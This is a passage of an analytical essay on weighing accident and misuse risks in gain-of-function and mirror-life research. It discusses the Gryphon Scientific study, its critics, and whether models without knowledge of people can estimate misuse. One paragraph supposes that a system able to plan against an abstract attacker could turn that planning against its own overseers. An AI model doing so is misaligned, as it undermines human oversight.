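Suppose, as before, that there are 10,000 readers and that a successful attack would kill a million people, and that the paper raises an attempt's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02. If one reader in a million would attempt an attack with or without the paper, publication adds 100 expected deaths. If the publicity also doubles the number of attempts, it adds 300. Even a warning that contains no new technical detail, and so leaves *p*₁ equal to *p*₀, would add 100 expected deaths by doubling the attempts.

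Biosafety officers can usually publish their estimates of accident risk without making accidents more likely. Reading Klotz's estimate of about one release per institution every 400 years does not make technicians more likely to drop a vial, and it might make some of them more careful. A thief could use a list of careless laboratories to choose a target, but that would be misuse, not an accident. Security reviewers, however, have to consider who will read their assessment, because if they publicly reject an experiment on the grounds that it would work too well, they also tell everybody that it would probably work.

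The researchers who measured uplift faced this problem themselves. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' results before allowing it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own paper is a potential attention hazard, because it tells people with little training that AI could help them do expert work. They left out operational details and published anyway, arguing that concealment would make it harder for governments and developers to prepare. That judgement depends on how the paper would affect both the officials who might improve the safeguards and the people who might try to get past them.

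## One study that assessed accidents, attacks and published information

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research and asked its biosecurity advisory board, which had reviewed the influenza papers two years earlier, to recommend a policy. The board wanted an independent estimate of the risks first. In March 2015 the National Institutes of Health gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to produce one, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

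The board asked the contractor to assess a long list of risks, which the bioethicist Michael Selgelid sets out in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute. The list included laboratory accidents, crime and terrorism, and the information hazards of published studies, which the board called "information risk". One team therefore had to judge the same experiments, on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, for all three dangers. Rocco Casagrande led the work, which took eight months and filled about a thousand pages. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarised the results for the board that January.

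### Accidents

Gryphon calculated accident risk by multiplying the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. It used a different kind of model for each.

For the first, Gryphon built fault trees. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as an infected worker going home, and works backwards to the combinations of mistakes and breakdowns that could cause it. The team rarely knew the exact probability of each mistake, so it used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from the plausible range for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. For the second, Gryphon used a branching process, which follows an infection from person to person and randomly generates the number of people each case infects. For the third, it used epidemic models that divide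 the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered.

The fault trees produced these estimates of how likely a laboratory-acquired infection is, compared with work on seasonal influenza:

| Pathogen | Relative chance of infection | Range from the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 1 (by definition) | – |
| Avian influenza | 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| Pandemic influenza | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
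| SARS coronavirus | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| MERS coronavirus | 0.01 | 0.006 to 0.02 |

The table's figure for seasonal flu is based on a laboratory at the second of the four standard containment levels, while the others are based on the third, where workers have extra respiratory protection. The table therefore does not show that SARS is less infectious than seasonal flu. The avian flu figure is high mainly because it includes infections of wild birds.

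The ranges look surprisingly narrow for a subject with so little data. The human error rates that Gryphon borrowed from other industries may be wrong, but if the true rate is *h* times the assumed one at both laboratories in a comparison, the ratio between them is *h* × *r*₁ divided by *h* × *r*₂, and *h* cancels. If people who handle SARS are more careful than people who handle seasonal flu, *h* will differ between the laboratories and the ratio will be wrong too.

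Gryphon was much less sure of the absolute risk. It knew of no laboratory-acquired infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal influenza. It assumed that three had gone unnoticed, and calculated that the 100 laboratories together might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Three was a guess, but a reasonable one if the record is complete, because with a true average of three infections in 20 years, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none.

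Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, doubted that the record was complete. Flu researchers who catch flu will probably assume they caught it outside the laboratory, and many infections cause no symptoms. Klotz also complained that Gryphon had ignored the accident reports from select agent laboratories.

Another objection was to Gryphon's estimate of how often a laboratory-acquired infection would lead to a pandemic. For seasonal flu, Gryphon estimated that 2% of these infections would cause a local outbreak and 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so 0.4% of infections would lead to a pandemic. Klotz thought the local outbreak was an unnecessary step, because published models gave a single infected person a 10% to 30% chance of starting a pandemic. But every pandemic begins with a local outbreak, so the disagreement seems to be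 about how often a laboratory would notice and isolate an infected worker in time.

Klotz nevertheless used Gryphon's numbers to calculate the risk from a flu virus that kills 5% of the people it infects, and got 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz's own 2019 estimate, based on select agent records, was about 8,700, more than 500 times higher. It assumed fewer deaths in each pandemic but used a release rate about 55 times higher and a chance of a pandemic nearly 40 times higher. The two estimates differed this much even though accident risk was the part of the study with the most elaborate mathematics.

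Other critics thought Gryphon had exaggerated. NSABB (2016), the minutes of the January meeting, records Ron Fouchier's complaint that the study left out the extra precautions in laboratories like his. Casagrande told the board that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the study and should not be the basis for policy.

Relative figures avoid this problem, but they can't show whether a risk is tolerable. In slides from February 2016, Casagrande considers an experiment that would make an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape control and ten times as deadly, raising the risk 20- to 30-fold. If work with the natural virus causes one expected death every thousand years, few people would object to the increase. If it causes ten expected deaths a year, the same increase would bring the total to 200 to 300 a year.

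Gryphon's summary compared the modified pandemic viruses with the natural 1918 influenza virus, because there had been little discussion of stopping work on that virus. Tom Inglesby, of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, objected that such a dangerous virus should not set the threshold of acceptable risk. By February the comparison had changed. The team had realised that people who caught the related 2009 pandemic virus had some protection against the 1918 strain, so another historical strain became the riskiest.

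### Where people entered the accident estimate

Scientific papers often leave out how frequently a laboratory repeats an experiment or how much virus it keeps, so Gryphon Scientific asked the scientists who did the work and used their answers to set the ranges for its simulation. Gryphon's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) also has separate sets of questions for biosafety officials, hospital staff and local health officials. Most of the questions were about routines, and the answers could go into a model as frequencies. Judging whether to believe the answers is harder, because scientists whose funding was at stake had a reason to describe their laboratories favourably.

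Human error dominated the results. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, give the example of an exhaust fan, which the team estimated was about 30 times less likely to fail than somebody was to respond wrongly to its failure alarm. People also affect what happens after an exposure. A worker who reports it immediately and goes into isolation is much less likely to infect anyone else than one who panics or hopes for the best.

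Casagrande warned the board that people may act differently during an outbreak, which is one reason why nobody can use a rise in transmission between caged ferrets to calculate the rise in a human city. Inglesby thought the study relied too much on people changing their behaviour, and saw no evidence that such changes effectively reduced the spread of viruses like influenza. Casagrande agreed that a community would struggle to keep up social isolation for months or years.

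As in other accident estimates, Gryphon could represent all of this with rates and averages.

### Attacks on laboratories

To assess attacks, Gryphon listed what malicious people had done and what security measures laboratories had. From this it identified plausible threats, including bombings, thefts and sabotage by employees. It then matched each threat with an accident that would have a similar outcome and used the same outbreak models.

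The main difference was that laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them after an accident. A member of the public who is infected covertly has no reason to suspect anything and is much more likely to start an outbreak, so a few such attacks could be as dangerous as a larger number of accidents. Gryphon calculated the break-even rate, at which misuse risk equals the whole accident risk, as one covert infection of the public every 50 to 200 years.

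To see how such a figure arises, suppose that accidents infect one worker every two years and that 2% of these infections start a local outbreak. Accidents then start one outbreak a century. If a covert infection of the public always starts an outbreak, one such attack a century carries the same risk. If accidents infect a worker only once every 20 years, one attack every thousand years carries the same risk. The break-even rate of attacks is therefore proportional to the rate of laboratory-acquired infections, which was the number Gryphon knew least about.

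Gryphon did not estimate how often covert infections happen. It listed thefts of animals, equipment and virus stocks as events of this kind, and said they had happened often enough for biosecurity to deserve as much consideration as biosafety. This is weak support, because a theft alone does not infect anybody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report that the study listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. The crimes killed one person in total, and the only terrorist incident that killed anybody was the 2001 anthrax attack. People try to misuse biology fairly often, but none of the listed cases came close to a deliberate pandemic.

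Experts at the January meeting disagreed about how much attention attacks deserved. Inglesby doubted that past incidents could predict future ones, but found Gryphon's conclusion notable because accidents had dominated the debate for three years. Gigi Gronvall, from the same centre, argued that accidents were the main source of risk and that policy should focus on them.

### Published information

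Gryphon assessed information risk qualitatively. Its analysts tabulated the traits that gain-of-function experiments might give a virus. For each trait, they considered whether it would be useful to an attacker, whether anyone had published a way to produce it, how much skill the published method required, and which groups had both the ability and the motive to use it. They held that information risk remained only where a trait was useful to an attacker and the method was still unpublished.

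By this test, influenza research carried minimal remaining risk because scientists had already published methods for producing the traits in question, though some methods required expertise or achieved only part of the effect. Scientists had published much less about coronaviruses, so Gryphon judged that significant risk remained. It added that the dangerous experiments were hard to do because scientists had no suitable laboratory animals for much of this work.

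The test makes sense for deciding whether to publish one more paper, since repeating a published method gives attackers little extra help. But it gives perverse results as a measure of danger, because each dangerous method that scientists publish reduces the information risk that "remains". A field whose dangerous methods were all public would have no information risk by this test.

David Relman rejected the verdict on influenza. He argued that nobody can know every actor's motives in all circumstances, and that somebody could combine new findings with old ones. He also said that publication can increase accident risk, because scientists elsewhere may repeat an experiment in less safe laboratories. Casagrande agreed that many of Relman's scenarios were possible, but replied that attackers would gain little by improving strains that already spread very easily.

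Gryphon's conclusion about influenza has become less convincing. Gryphon treated the risk from a published method as already "realized", even when the method required skill that few people had. In 2016, people without that skill could do little with such a paper. Recent trials with novices found that language models can now supply some of the missing expertise, at least for desk work. A method can therefore become more dangerous long after its publication, even if nobody publishes anything new.

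The study correctly identified a risk with coronaviruses, but its reassurance soon became outdated because research expanded enormously after covid-19 appeared, and scientists quickly found animals in which to study how the new virus spread. It is harder to say how much information risk remains today. Much of this new literature would have reduced that risk under Gryphon's test.

Covid-19 is also relevant to the accident estimate. Gryphon thought the natural coronaviruses known in 2016 had a minimal chance of causing a pandemic, partly because public health measures worked well against them. Klotz had warned that the study relied too heavily on quarantine. A new virus caused covid-19, so the pandemic did not prove Gryphon wrong about SARS or MERS, but Klotz's warning now seems more plausible.

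### Doubling the accident risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie turned Gryphon's findings into a single estimate for the world. They wanted to know how likely a biological catastrophe was to end humanity, and one of their three methods began with accidents in gain-of-function research. From a draft of Gryphon's report they took an annual chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse. They then assumed that the United States did a quarter of the relevant research and multiplied by four:

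0.002% × 2 × 4 = 0.016%

0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.8%

This gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year of a pandemic from such research. They guessed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The annual chance of that outcome was therefore between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

They justified the doubling by saying that Gryphon had found misuse about as serious as accidents. Gryphon actually found that misuse would match accidents *if* somebody covertly infected the public once every 50 to 200 years. If such attacks happen *f* times as often as this break-even rate, the combined risk is the accident risk multiplied by 1 + *f*, so doubling assumes that *f* is exactly 1. If the break-even rate is one attack a century, the accident risk should rise by only 10% if attacks happen once in a thousand years, but should be multiplied by 11 if they happen once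 a decade. Gryphon's results don't show which of these rates is closest to the real one.

The doubling also leaves out the misuse of published results. Snyder-Beattie knew about this gap, since Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) noted in the same month, in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, that Gryphon had not quantified this risk. Multiplying by four also assumes that laboratories abroad are as safe as American ones, an assumption Relman had criticised Gryphon for making.

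Millett and Snyder-Beattie presented their figures only as rough orders of magnitude, so the doubling makes little difference. The accident range they started with spans a factor of 50, and they called the one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". The philosopher David Thorstad, who examined their estimates in a series of essays, argues in *Exaggerating the risks part 13* that the initial arguments for a high near-term risk of extinction from biology do not overcome the reasons for doubting it. Whoever is right about extinction, the calculation is not evidence that misuse and accidents are equally likely to cause a pandemic, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed this from the start.

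### Would better data have helped?

Gryphon's team decided to treat the dangers differently before it had much evidence. In May 2015, two months after winning the contract, Casagrande presented a plan that already called for "sophisticated, quantitative modeling" of accidents and treated biosecurity as a separate task with its own methods. The team may have been right about which methods each subject allowed. It did not produce a number for information risk, but a larger effort might have produced one.

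The accident estimate also lacked data that somebody could have collected. The government had asked for an absolute measure of accident risk, but Ritterson and Casagrande write that the team could provide only a relative one because data were missing. They found only one set of measured error rates from biological laboratories, and it was for animal bites. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, and apparently nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

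The study contrasted this with aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. Another airline's plane had narrowly avoided a similar crash a few weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The government then set up a system through which crews could report mistakes without fear of punishment. Accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s, though better aircraft and training presumably account for some of the decline.

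Ritterson and Casagrande thought that $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of the main US funder of infectious disease research, would be enough to make significant progress on biosafety. Gryphon Scientific's *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research is Critically Needed* (2019) also called for funding and put the cost at $10 million. In 2023, *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* reported that the country still had neither an applied biosafety research programme nor an anonymous system for reporting accidents with the most dangerous pathogens. Much of the uncertainty about accidents therefore came from neglect of biosafety research and accident reporting.

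Gryphon didn't quantify the benefits of the research either, although estimating them doesn't require predicting what an enemy will do. Farquhar and colleagues consider benefits the hardest of all to estimate, harder than malicious acts, because nobody knows in advance what a study will discover. *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, still found no broad agreement on how far this kind of research had led directly to vaccines. So a risk or benefit can be impossible to quantify even when the difficulty has nothing to do with anyone's intentions.

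More research could also reduce some of the uncertainty about misuse. Gryphon Scientific had already used outbreak models to estimate the consequences of an attack. Experiments can replace guesses about what attackers are able to do. Researchers can test how much skill a method requires, and by 2023 Gryphon was planning to test how much language models could help adversaries with different levels of knowledge.

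A reporting system would help estimate the frequency of accidents, because laboratories make many small mistakes that resemble the serious ones, and most workers will admit to them if nobody punishes them for it. It wouldn't do the same for attacks, because people who are planning one don't report their near misses. Farquhar and colleagues point out that insurance companies sell cover against terrorism, which shows that rough estimates are possible. But an insurer can cap its losses and change its prices every year, while reviewers who approve a dangerous experiment can't take back the results if they misjudged who would read them.

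Decisions about research can also change the number of people who try to misuse it. At the January meeting, Relman proposed that nobody should create a new agent that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Drew Endy, a member of the board, saw the value of a clear rule but worried that some malevolent people might take up this research partly because the board had declared it unacceptable.

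## Does judging misuse require a model of people?

No fact about a virus could reveal how many people would take up an experiment because a board had condemned it, as Endy feared. His example supports a general argument that a human-free model, one that leaves out people's wants, beliefs and choices, cannot judge misuse:

1. Misuse passes through somebody's deliberate choice.
2. How likely it is depends on people's aims, skills and access to materials.
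3. Facts about an experiment do not fix those aims, skills and access.
4. A human-free model has no other facts.

Therefore such a model cannot estimate misuse risk.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but a model that can't estimate the risk of misuse might still contribute to the estimate. Similarly, a surveyor can't predict what buyers will pay for a house, but the survey helps a buyer decide what to offer.

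### Testing the premises

Misuse requires a deliberate choice almost by definition. Weapons programmes that kill people by mistake are harder to classify. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk came from a military plant, but nobody intended it, so it counts as an accident and is not a counterexample. But the number of accidents at weapons plants depends on how many governments decide to build such plants, so a model that leaves out people would be poor at predicting this kind of accident too.

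A more serious objection to the claim that misuse depends on aims, skills and access is that insurers price burglary cover from past claims, without a theory of burglars. They can do this because there are enough burglaries each year for the motives to average out. The same method doesn't work for deliberate pandemics, because there are no past cases to count and a new experimental result could change the rate.

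The objection is stronger in extreme cases. Suppose some number of people can carry out an attack, and each independently has the same small chance of trying.

| People able to attack | Chance of an attempt if one in a million would try | Chance if one in 10,000 would try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

A hundredfold disagreement about people's aims changes the answer almost a hundredfold in the middle row, but makes practically no difference in the other two. If nobody can do something, or if almost anybody can, a reviewer needs to know very little about human motives. The bottom row still depends on a crude assumption about people, that the share who would try is not around one in ten billion.

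Work by Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, gives some support to the claim that facts about the experiment aren't enough to judge misuse. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) describes one pathway for an attacker and another for a laboratory accident. Both run from an idea through planning, acquiring materials and handling them, and both can end with people exposed. Batalis points out that much of the information gathered during planning could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, because the science is the same whatever the intended use.

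The equipment and training needed to repeat an experiment limit who can misuse it, but the number of people who have that training depends on society. Even if an experiment takes a rare machine and ten years of training to repeat, the number of people with that training can rise tenfold because a country opens new universities, without any change to the experiment.

According to the last premise, a human-free model has only physical facts to work with. Scientific data, however, contain many traces of people. A database of medicines shows which illnesses somebody wanted to cure, and the choice of experiments in a journal shows what somebody would fund. A capable model might infer from these traces that people exist and want things, and perhaps some of what they want. It would then no longer be human-free, so the premise holds by definition. But developers could wrongly believe that their system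 is human-free, since deleting every text about people might not delete all the evidence of them.

### People are physical systems too

A physicalist could reject the whole argument. People consist of atoms, so a complete physical model of the world would include terrorists and everything they will do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a similar idea in *True Believers* (1981). He imagined Martians who could predict the movements of every particle on Earth without thinking of anyone as having beliefs or desires. They could foresee how a stockbroker's fingers would move while placing an order by telephone. Dennett argued that they would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

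An attacker can also carry out one plan in many ways, such as ordering equipment by telephone or email, or waiting a month if the first supplier refuses. A model that grouped all these as ways of pursuing the same plan would represent what the attacker wanted, even if its developers called the variable something else, so it would not be human-free. Without this grouping, the model would have to track the atoms of every possible attacker separately, and nobody could collect the measurements or run the calculation.

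The objection is right that human choices involve no special substance, but this doesn't help in estimating misuse without a model of people. A system that could predict attackers from their atoms could predict its supervisors the same way, and leaving people out was meant to prevent that.

### Counting the steps to mass harm

A model could avoid the question of motive by assuming that somebody competent is certain to attempt an attack. It would then work out how few steps and materials separate a result from mass harm. Physical facts determine many of these steps. This approach gives an upper limit on misuse risk, because the real chance of an attempt can't be more than one.

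If the limit is low, so that even a skilled attacker with the full results could do only trivial harm, reviewers can stop thinking about misuse without forming any opinion about terrorists. But they have to trust that the model covers every route to harm. The Berkeley physicists of 1940 overlooked the connection between their experiment and fission, and a model could have a similar gap.

We learn much less from a high limit, because a lot of ordinary science has one. A hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from a sick patient already has a live pathogen, and so does any laboratory testing a vaccine against one. A rule that stopped all work above a strict limit would close the hospital laboratory along with the influenza project.

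Counting steps can also rank experiments in the wrong order, because some steps are harder than others. An attacker with a 90% chance of completing each of five steps has a 59% chance of completing them all, while an attacker with a 10% chance at each of two steps has only a 1% chance. The model could multiply the estimated chances of success at each step, but those estimates depend on who is attempting the steps. Professional forecasters' estimates for the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial were badly wrong, even though the forecasters knew what the tasks were.

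Simply counting steps also ignores what is already widely known. Suppose one paper is two steps from disaster along a route that textbooks describe, and another is six steps away but solves the problem that made every previous attempt fail. The first paper would count as more dangerous, although publishing it would add almost nothing to the danger. A better model would measure how much each result shortens the easiest available route, and that wouldn't require any psychology.

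Even the improved ranking would be wrong when different people would use different results. Imagine that a few wealthy governments could use result X to kill a million people, but none of them wants a weapon that would infect its own citizens. Almost anyone with a grudge could use result Y to kill a thousand. If the chance that somebody uses X is one in a million a year and the chance for Y is one in ten, the expected deaths are one a year from X and 100 from Y, but a worst-case model would rate X a thousand times as dangerous as Y.

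### An attacker without a psychology

For decades, cryptographers have defined security without modelling the attacker as a person. In the usual definitions, a cipher is secure if no procedure with a given amount of computing power has a realistic chance of breaking it, no matter who is attacking or why. A scientific model could treat misuse the same way by representing the attacker as an optimiser, a mathematical procedure that searches the available actions for the most harmful one.

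Whether an optimiser counts as a model of people depends on what the developers are trying to keep out. An optimiser has a goal and selects actions, but it isn't modelled on anyone, and a chess program can use one to predict its opponent's moves. It contains nothing about how to flatter a supervisor or frighten a voter. A model with an optimiser and no other knowledge of people is still human-free in the sense used here, and the user supplies the claim that some real person resembles the optimiser. But an optimiser isn't necessarily harmless, because a system that can plan against an abstract opponent could apply the same mathematics to its overseers once it learned that they existed.

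Someone also has to choose the optimiser's goal. The usual choice, maximum deaths, doesn't fit the cult that poisoned diners in Oregon, and it doesn't fully fit the anthrax attacker of 2001. The notes sent to news organisations told readers to take penicillin, which an attacker who cared only about the number of deaths would not have suggested. Terrorists also copy one another and stick to the guns and bombs they know, and some lose interest. An optimiser does none of these things, so it will usually exaggerate the danger from the cleverest plans.

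A model that counts only human deaths can underestimate other dangers. For example, someone who wanted to ruin a country's farmers might spread a disease that kills only livestock, and the model would score this attack as zero.

Cryptographers can ignore these differences because a good cipher keeps out every kind of attacker with little extra effort. Reviewers of experiments have no defence with so few drawbacks, because refusing research also means losing the vaccines and treatments it could produce.

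### Leaving one number blank

A model could also do the rest of the calculation and leave the question about hostile readers to people. Take the earlier example of a paper with 10,000 readers, an uplift of 0.01 and a million possible deaths. Multiplied together, these numbers come to 100 million, so misuse would cost 100 million expected deaths times the share of readers who would try to do harm. If accidents in the same project would cost 50 expected deaths, the two risks are equal when the share is:

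50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0000005

This is the break-even rate, 5 in 10 million. People then have to judge whether the real share is higher.

That is easier than estimating the share itself. If one reviewer thinks that one reader in a million is hostile and another thinks it is one in 10,000, their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both reviewers would conclude that misuse is the larger risk. Reviewers can also use the model to put the question in a more familiar form. With 10,000 readers per paper, 5 in 10 million amounts to one hostile reader for every 200 papers of this kind, and a security official might have some idea whether that is too many.

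The break-even rate is only as reliable as its inputs. Klotz's two calculations for influenza laboratories gave about 8,700 expected deaths a year with one set of inputs and 16.4 with Gryphon's. If those were this project's expected deaths from accidents, the break-even rates would be 87 in a million and 0.16 in a million. A reviewer who was sure that exactly one reader in a million was hostile would call accidents the larger risk in the first case and misuse in the second.

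The 100 million figure also involves facts about people. The number of readers who could follow the paper depends on education, and the studies of novices found that nobody can calculate uplift from the biology alone. A human-free model could supply the estimate of a million deaths and part of the reasoning about uplift, but it would have to get the rest from somebody else.

Equality with accident risk is also an odd standard, because making the laboratory safer lowers the break-even rate and so makes misuse seem more of a concern when nothing about it has changed. Reviewers would do better to compare the total harm with the benefits. If the research is expected to save 150 lives and accidents are expected to kill 50 people, the project is worth doing only if misuse is expected to kill fewer than 100. For the same paper, the hostile share would have to be below one in a million.

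### Mirror life

If an experiment's accident risk already outweighs its benefits, reviewers don't need to estimate how many terrorists there are, because any risk of misuse only strengthens the case against it. Mirror life is probably the best example.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein and colleagues think scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, 2026).

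Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a February 2019 meeting where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists discussed what the US National Science Foundation should fund. Mirror bacteria were one of their favourite proposals. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria to make new drugs. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalled that there were no immunologists or infectious disease specialists in the room.

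Five years later Glass and 37 other scientists published a warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had wanted to create mirror bacteria, and most had doubted that there was much danger. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. The scientists argue that it might fail to clear mirror bacteria, because it recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Mirror bacteria could then multiply inside people, animals and plants.

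Outside the body, bacteria die in large numbers because viruses infect them and other microbes eat them. Mirror bacteria would resist the viruses and might resist many of the predators, so they could spread like an invasive species. Scientists could design a strain to depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. Even laboratories with the highest containment have accidents. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every ecosystem.

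Adamala and colleagues saw few benefits to weigh against this danger, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicine without living bacteria. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is much smaller than they thought.

The argument would still work if nobody were malicious. If a release could kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, a one-in-a-million chance of it would mean 800 expected deaths, which is a lot for a project whose main products are available by other means. Adamala and colleagues do mention misuse. They explain that even a strain that could not survive outside the laboratory "would not be secure", since somebody else could remove the safeguards. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) likewise puts infection and ecological damage first and adds potential misuse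 as a further concern.

The accident argument depends on biological claims that biologists dispute. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, used mathematical models of ecosystems and found that mirror organisms would struggle to find digestible food and lose out to native species. They concluded that widespread establishment was "highly unlikely".

In July, six scientists, five of whom had signed the 2024 warning, objected that many of the models assumed that mirror and natural bacteria die at the same rate (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026, *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*). Suppose that the native bacteria in a pond grow by 10% a day and lose 10% a day, eight of those ten percentage points to viruses and predators. A mirror strain that can use only some of the food grows by 4% a day. It disappears if it also loses 10% a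 day, but it spreads if viruses and predators can't kill it, because it then loses only 2%.

Agashe and colleagues pointed out that when Pla-Mauri and colleagues included in their model a predator that attacked only native bacteria, the mirror strain could invade. This is a strong reply because it relies on the sceptics' own results. It shows that invasion is possible under conditions common in nature, but not how probable it is. Agashe and colleagues accept that this probability is likely to vary with the strain and the environment.

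Other scientists doubt the threat for different reasons. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, told Ornes that he would put mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, and that the risk is very hard to assess because so much is unknown. Some point out that certain sugars already exist in both mirror-image forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first held a similar view because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier stages of the immune response, which have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies.

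According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants in a September 2025 workshop said scientists would need to find out how quickly immune systems would respond to mirror cells, whether predators would eat them, and how they would compete with natural cells for nutrients. None of these questions is about motives, so a human-free model could work on all of them if it were allowed to represent human bodies. The scientists at the 2019 meeting needed an immunologist, and an expert on terrorism would probably not have noticed what they had missed.

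Regulators do have to consider what people might do when they decide what else to restrict. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would not be alive, so it couldn't escape and multiply, and the main worry is what somebody might build with it. Kate Adamala would stop research there, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. She told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list every remaining step. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks a mirror ribosome is much further from a mirror organism, and that mirror ribosomes could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can.

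Part of this disagreement is technical, but the rest is about who would continue the work. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of actors who might attempt it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the board and gives a bioterrorist, a rogue state and a curious scientist as possibilities. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the geneticist George Church goes further, saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. That person would still be far from finishing if most experts are right that mirror life is at least a decade away.

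The builder might also mean well. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to make mirror life completely safe and asking everyone to trust its containment. To predict whether a company would do this, and whether a government would believe it, a regulator has to know something about how companies and governments behave. The biology can justify a ban on mirror bacteria, but a regulator can't decide from the biology alone which earlier steps toward making them should also be banned.

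A high accident risk can also be enough to rule an experiment out, but a low accident risk doesn't show that the experiment is acceptable. For example, the drug-design software that proposed toxic molecules had no accident risk.

### Experts on people disagree too

Misuse estimates seem to lack more than a model of people, because even specialists who study attackers disagree widely about them. Crystal Boddie and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, asked several dozen experts how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years, and the answers covered almost the whole scale.

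The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The typical expert on biological risk put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1%. The typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.01%. The participants exchanged arguments for months, with rewards for persuasive ones, but their estimates hardly converged. These estimates include accidental releases, so some of the disagreement is probably about biology and laboratory safety.

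Even close colleagues can disagree about the same study, as Inglesby and Gronvall did about Gryphon's. One reason may be that each kind of specialist has only part of the knowledge required for an estimate. A scholar of terrorism may know why a group rejected biological weapons ten years ago, while a virologist may know whether a new result removes the difficulty that deterred it. Governments also keep much of the evidence about particular groups secret, so outside experts are partly guessing.

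A language model that had read everything published on terrorism would have a model of people, but it would learn the experts' disagreements along with the facts. It might combine their opinions into a single figure that could look much more certain than it was. Selgelid suggests in *Gain-of-Function Research* that accident risks may be more feasible to measure than malevolent use, and this would remain true even for a system that knew as much about people as anybody does.

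Knowledge of people still lets someone revise an estimate of misuse risk in response to news about them. An intelligence officer who learns that a violent group has begun recruiting microbiologists has good reason to raise the estimate, even if colleagues would disagree about how much. A model that leaves out people couldn't use that report, because nothing about the experiment has changed.

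## Rules that replace judgements about people with lists of outcomes

Funding agencies have to decide on grant proposals even when experts disagree about terrorists. To make this easier, officials can list in advance the experimental results that would be too dangerous and tell reviewers to look for them. The reviewer of an influenza proposal then has to predict whether the altered virus will spread more easily, but doesn't have to think about attackers. In principle, a human-free model could apply the same rule. The United States has used rules like this since 2012, though each version has still required some judgement about people.

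### Lists of agents

The 2012 policy applied to 15 pathogens and toxins, as Akst reported in *Risky Research Review*. If a project used one of them, reviewers looked for certain results, such as greater lethality or transmissibility. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government could then require precautions, and if these weren't enough, it could classify the research or stop paying for it.

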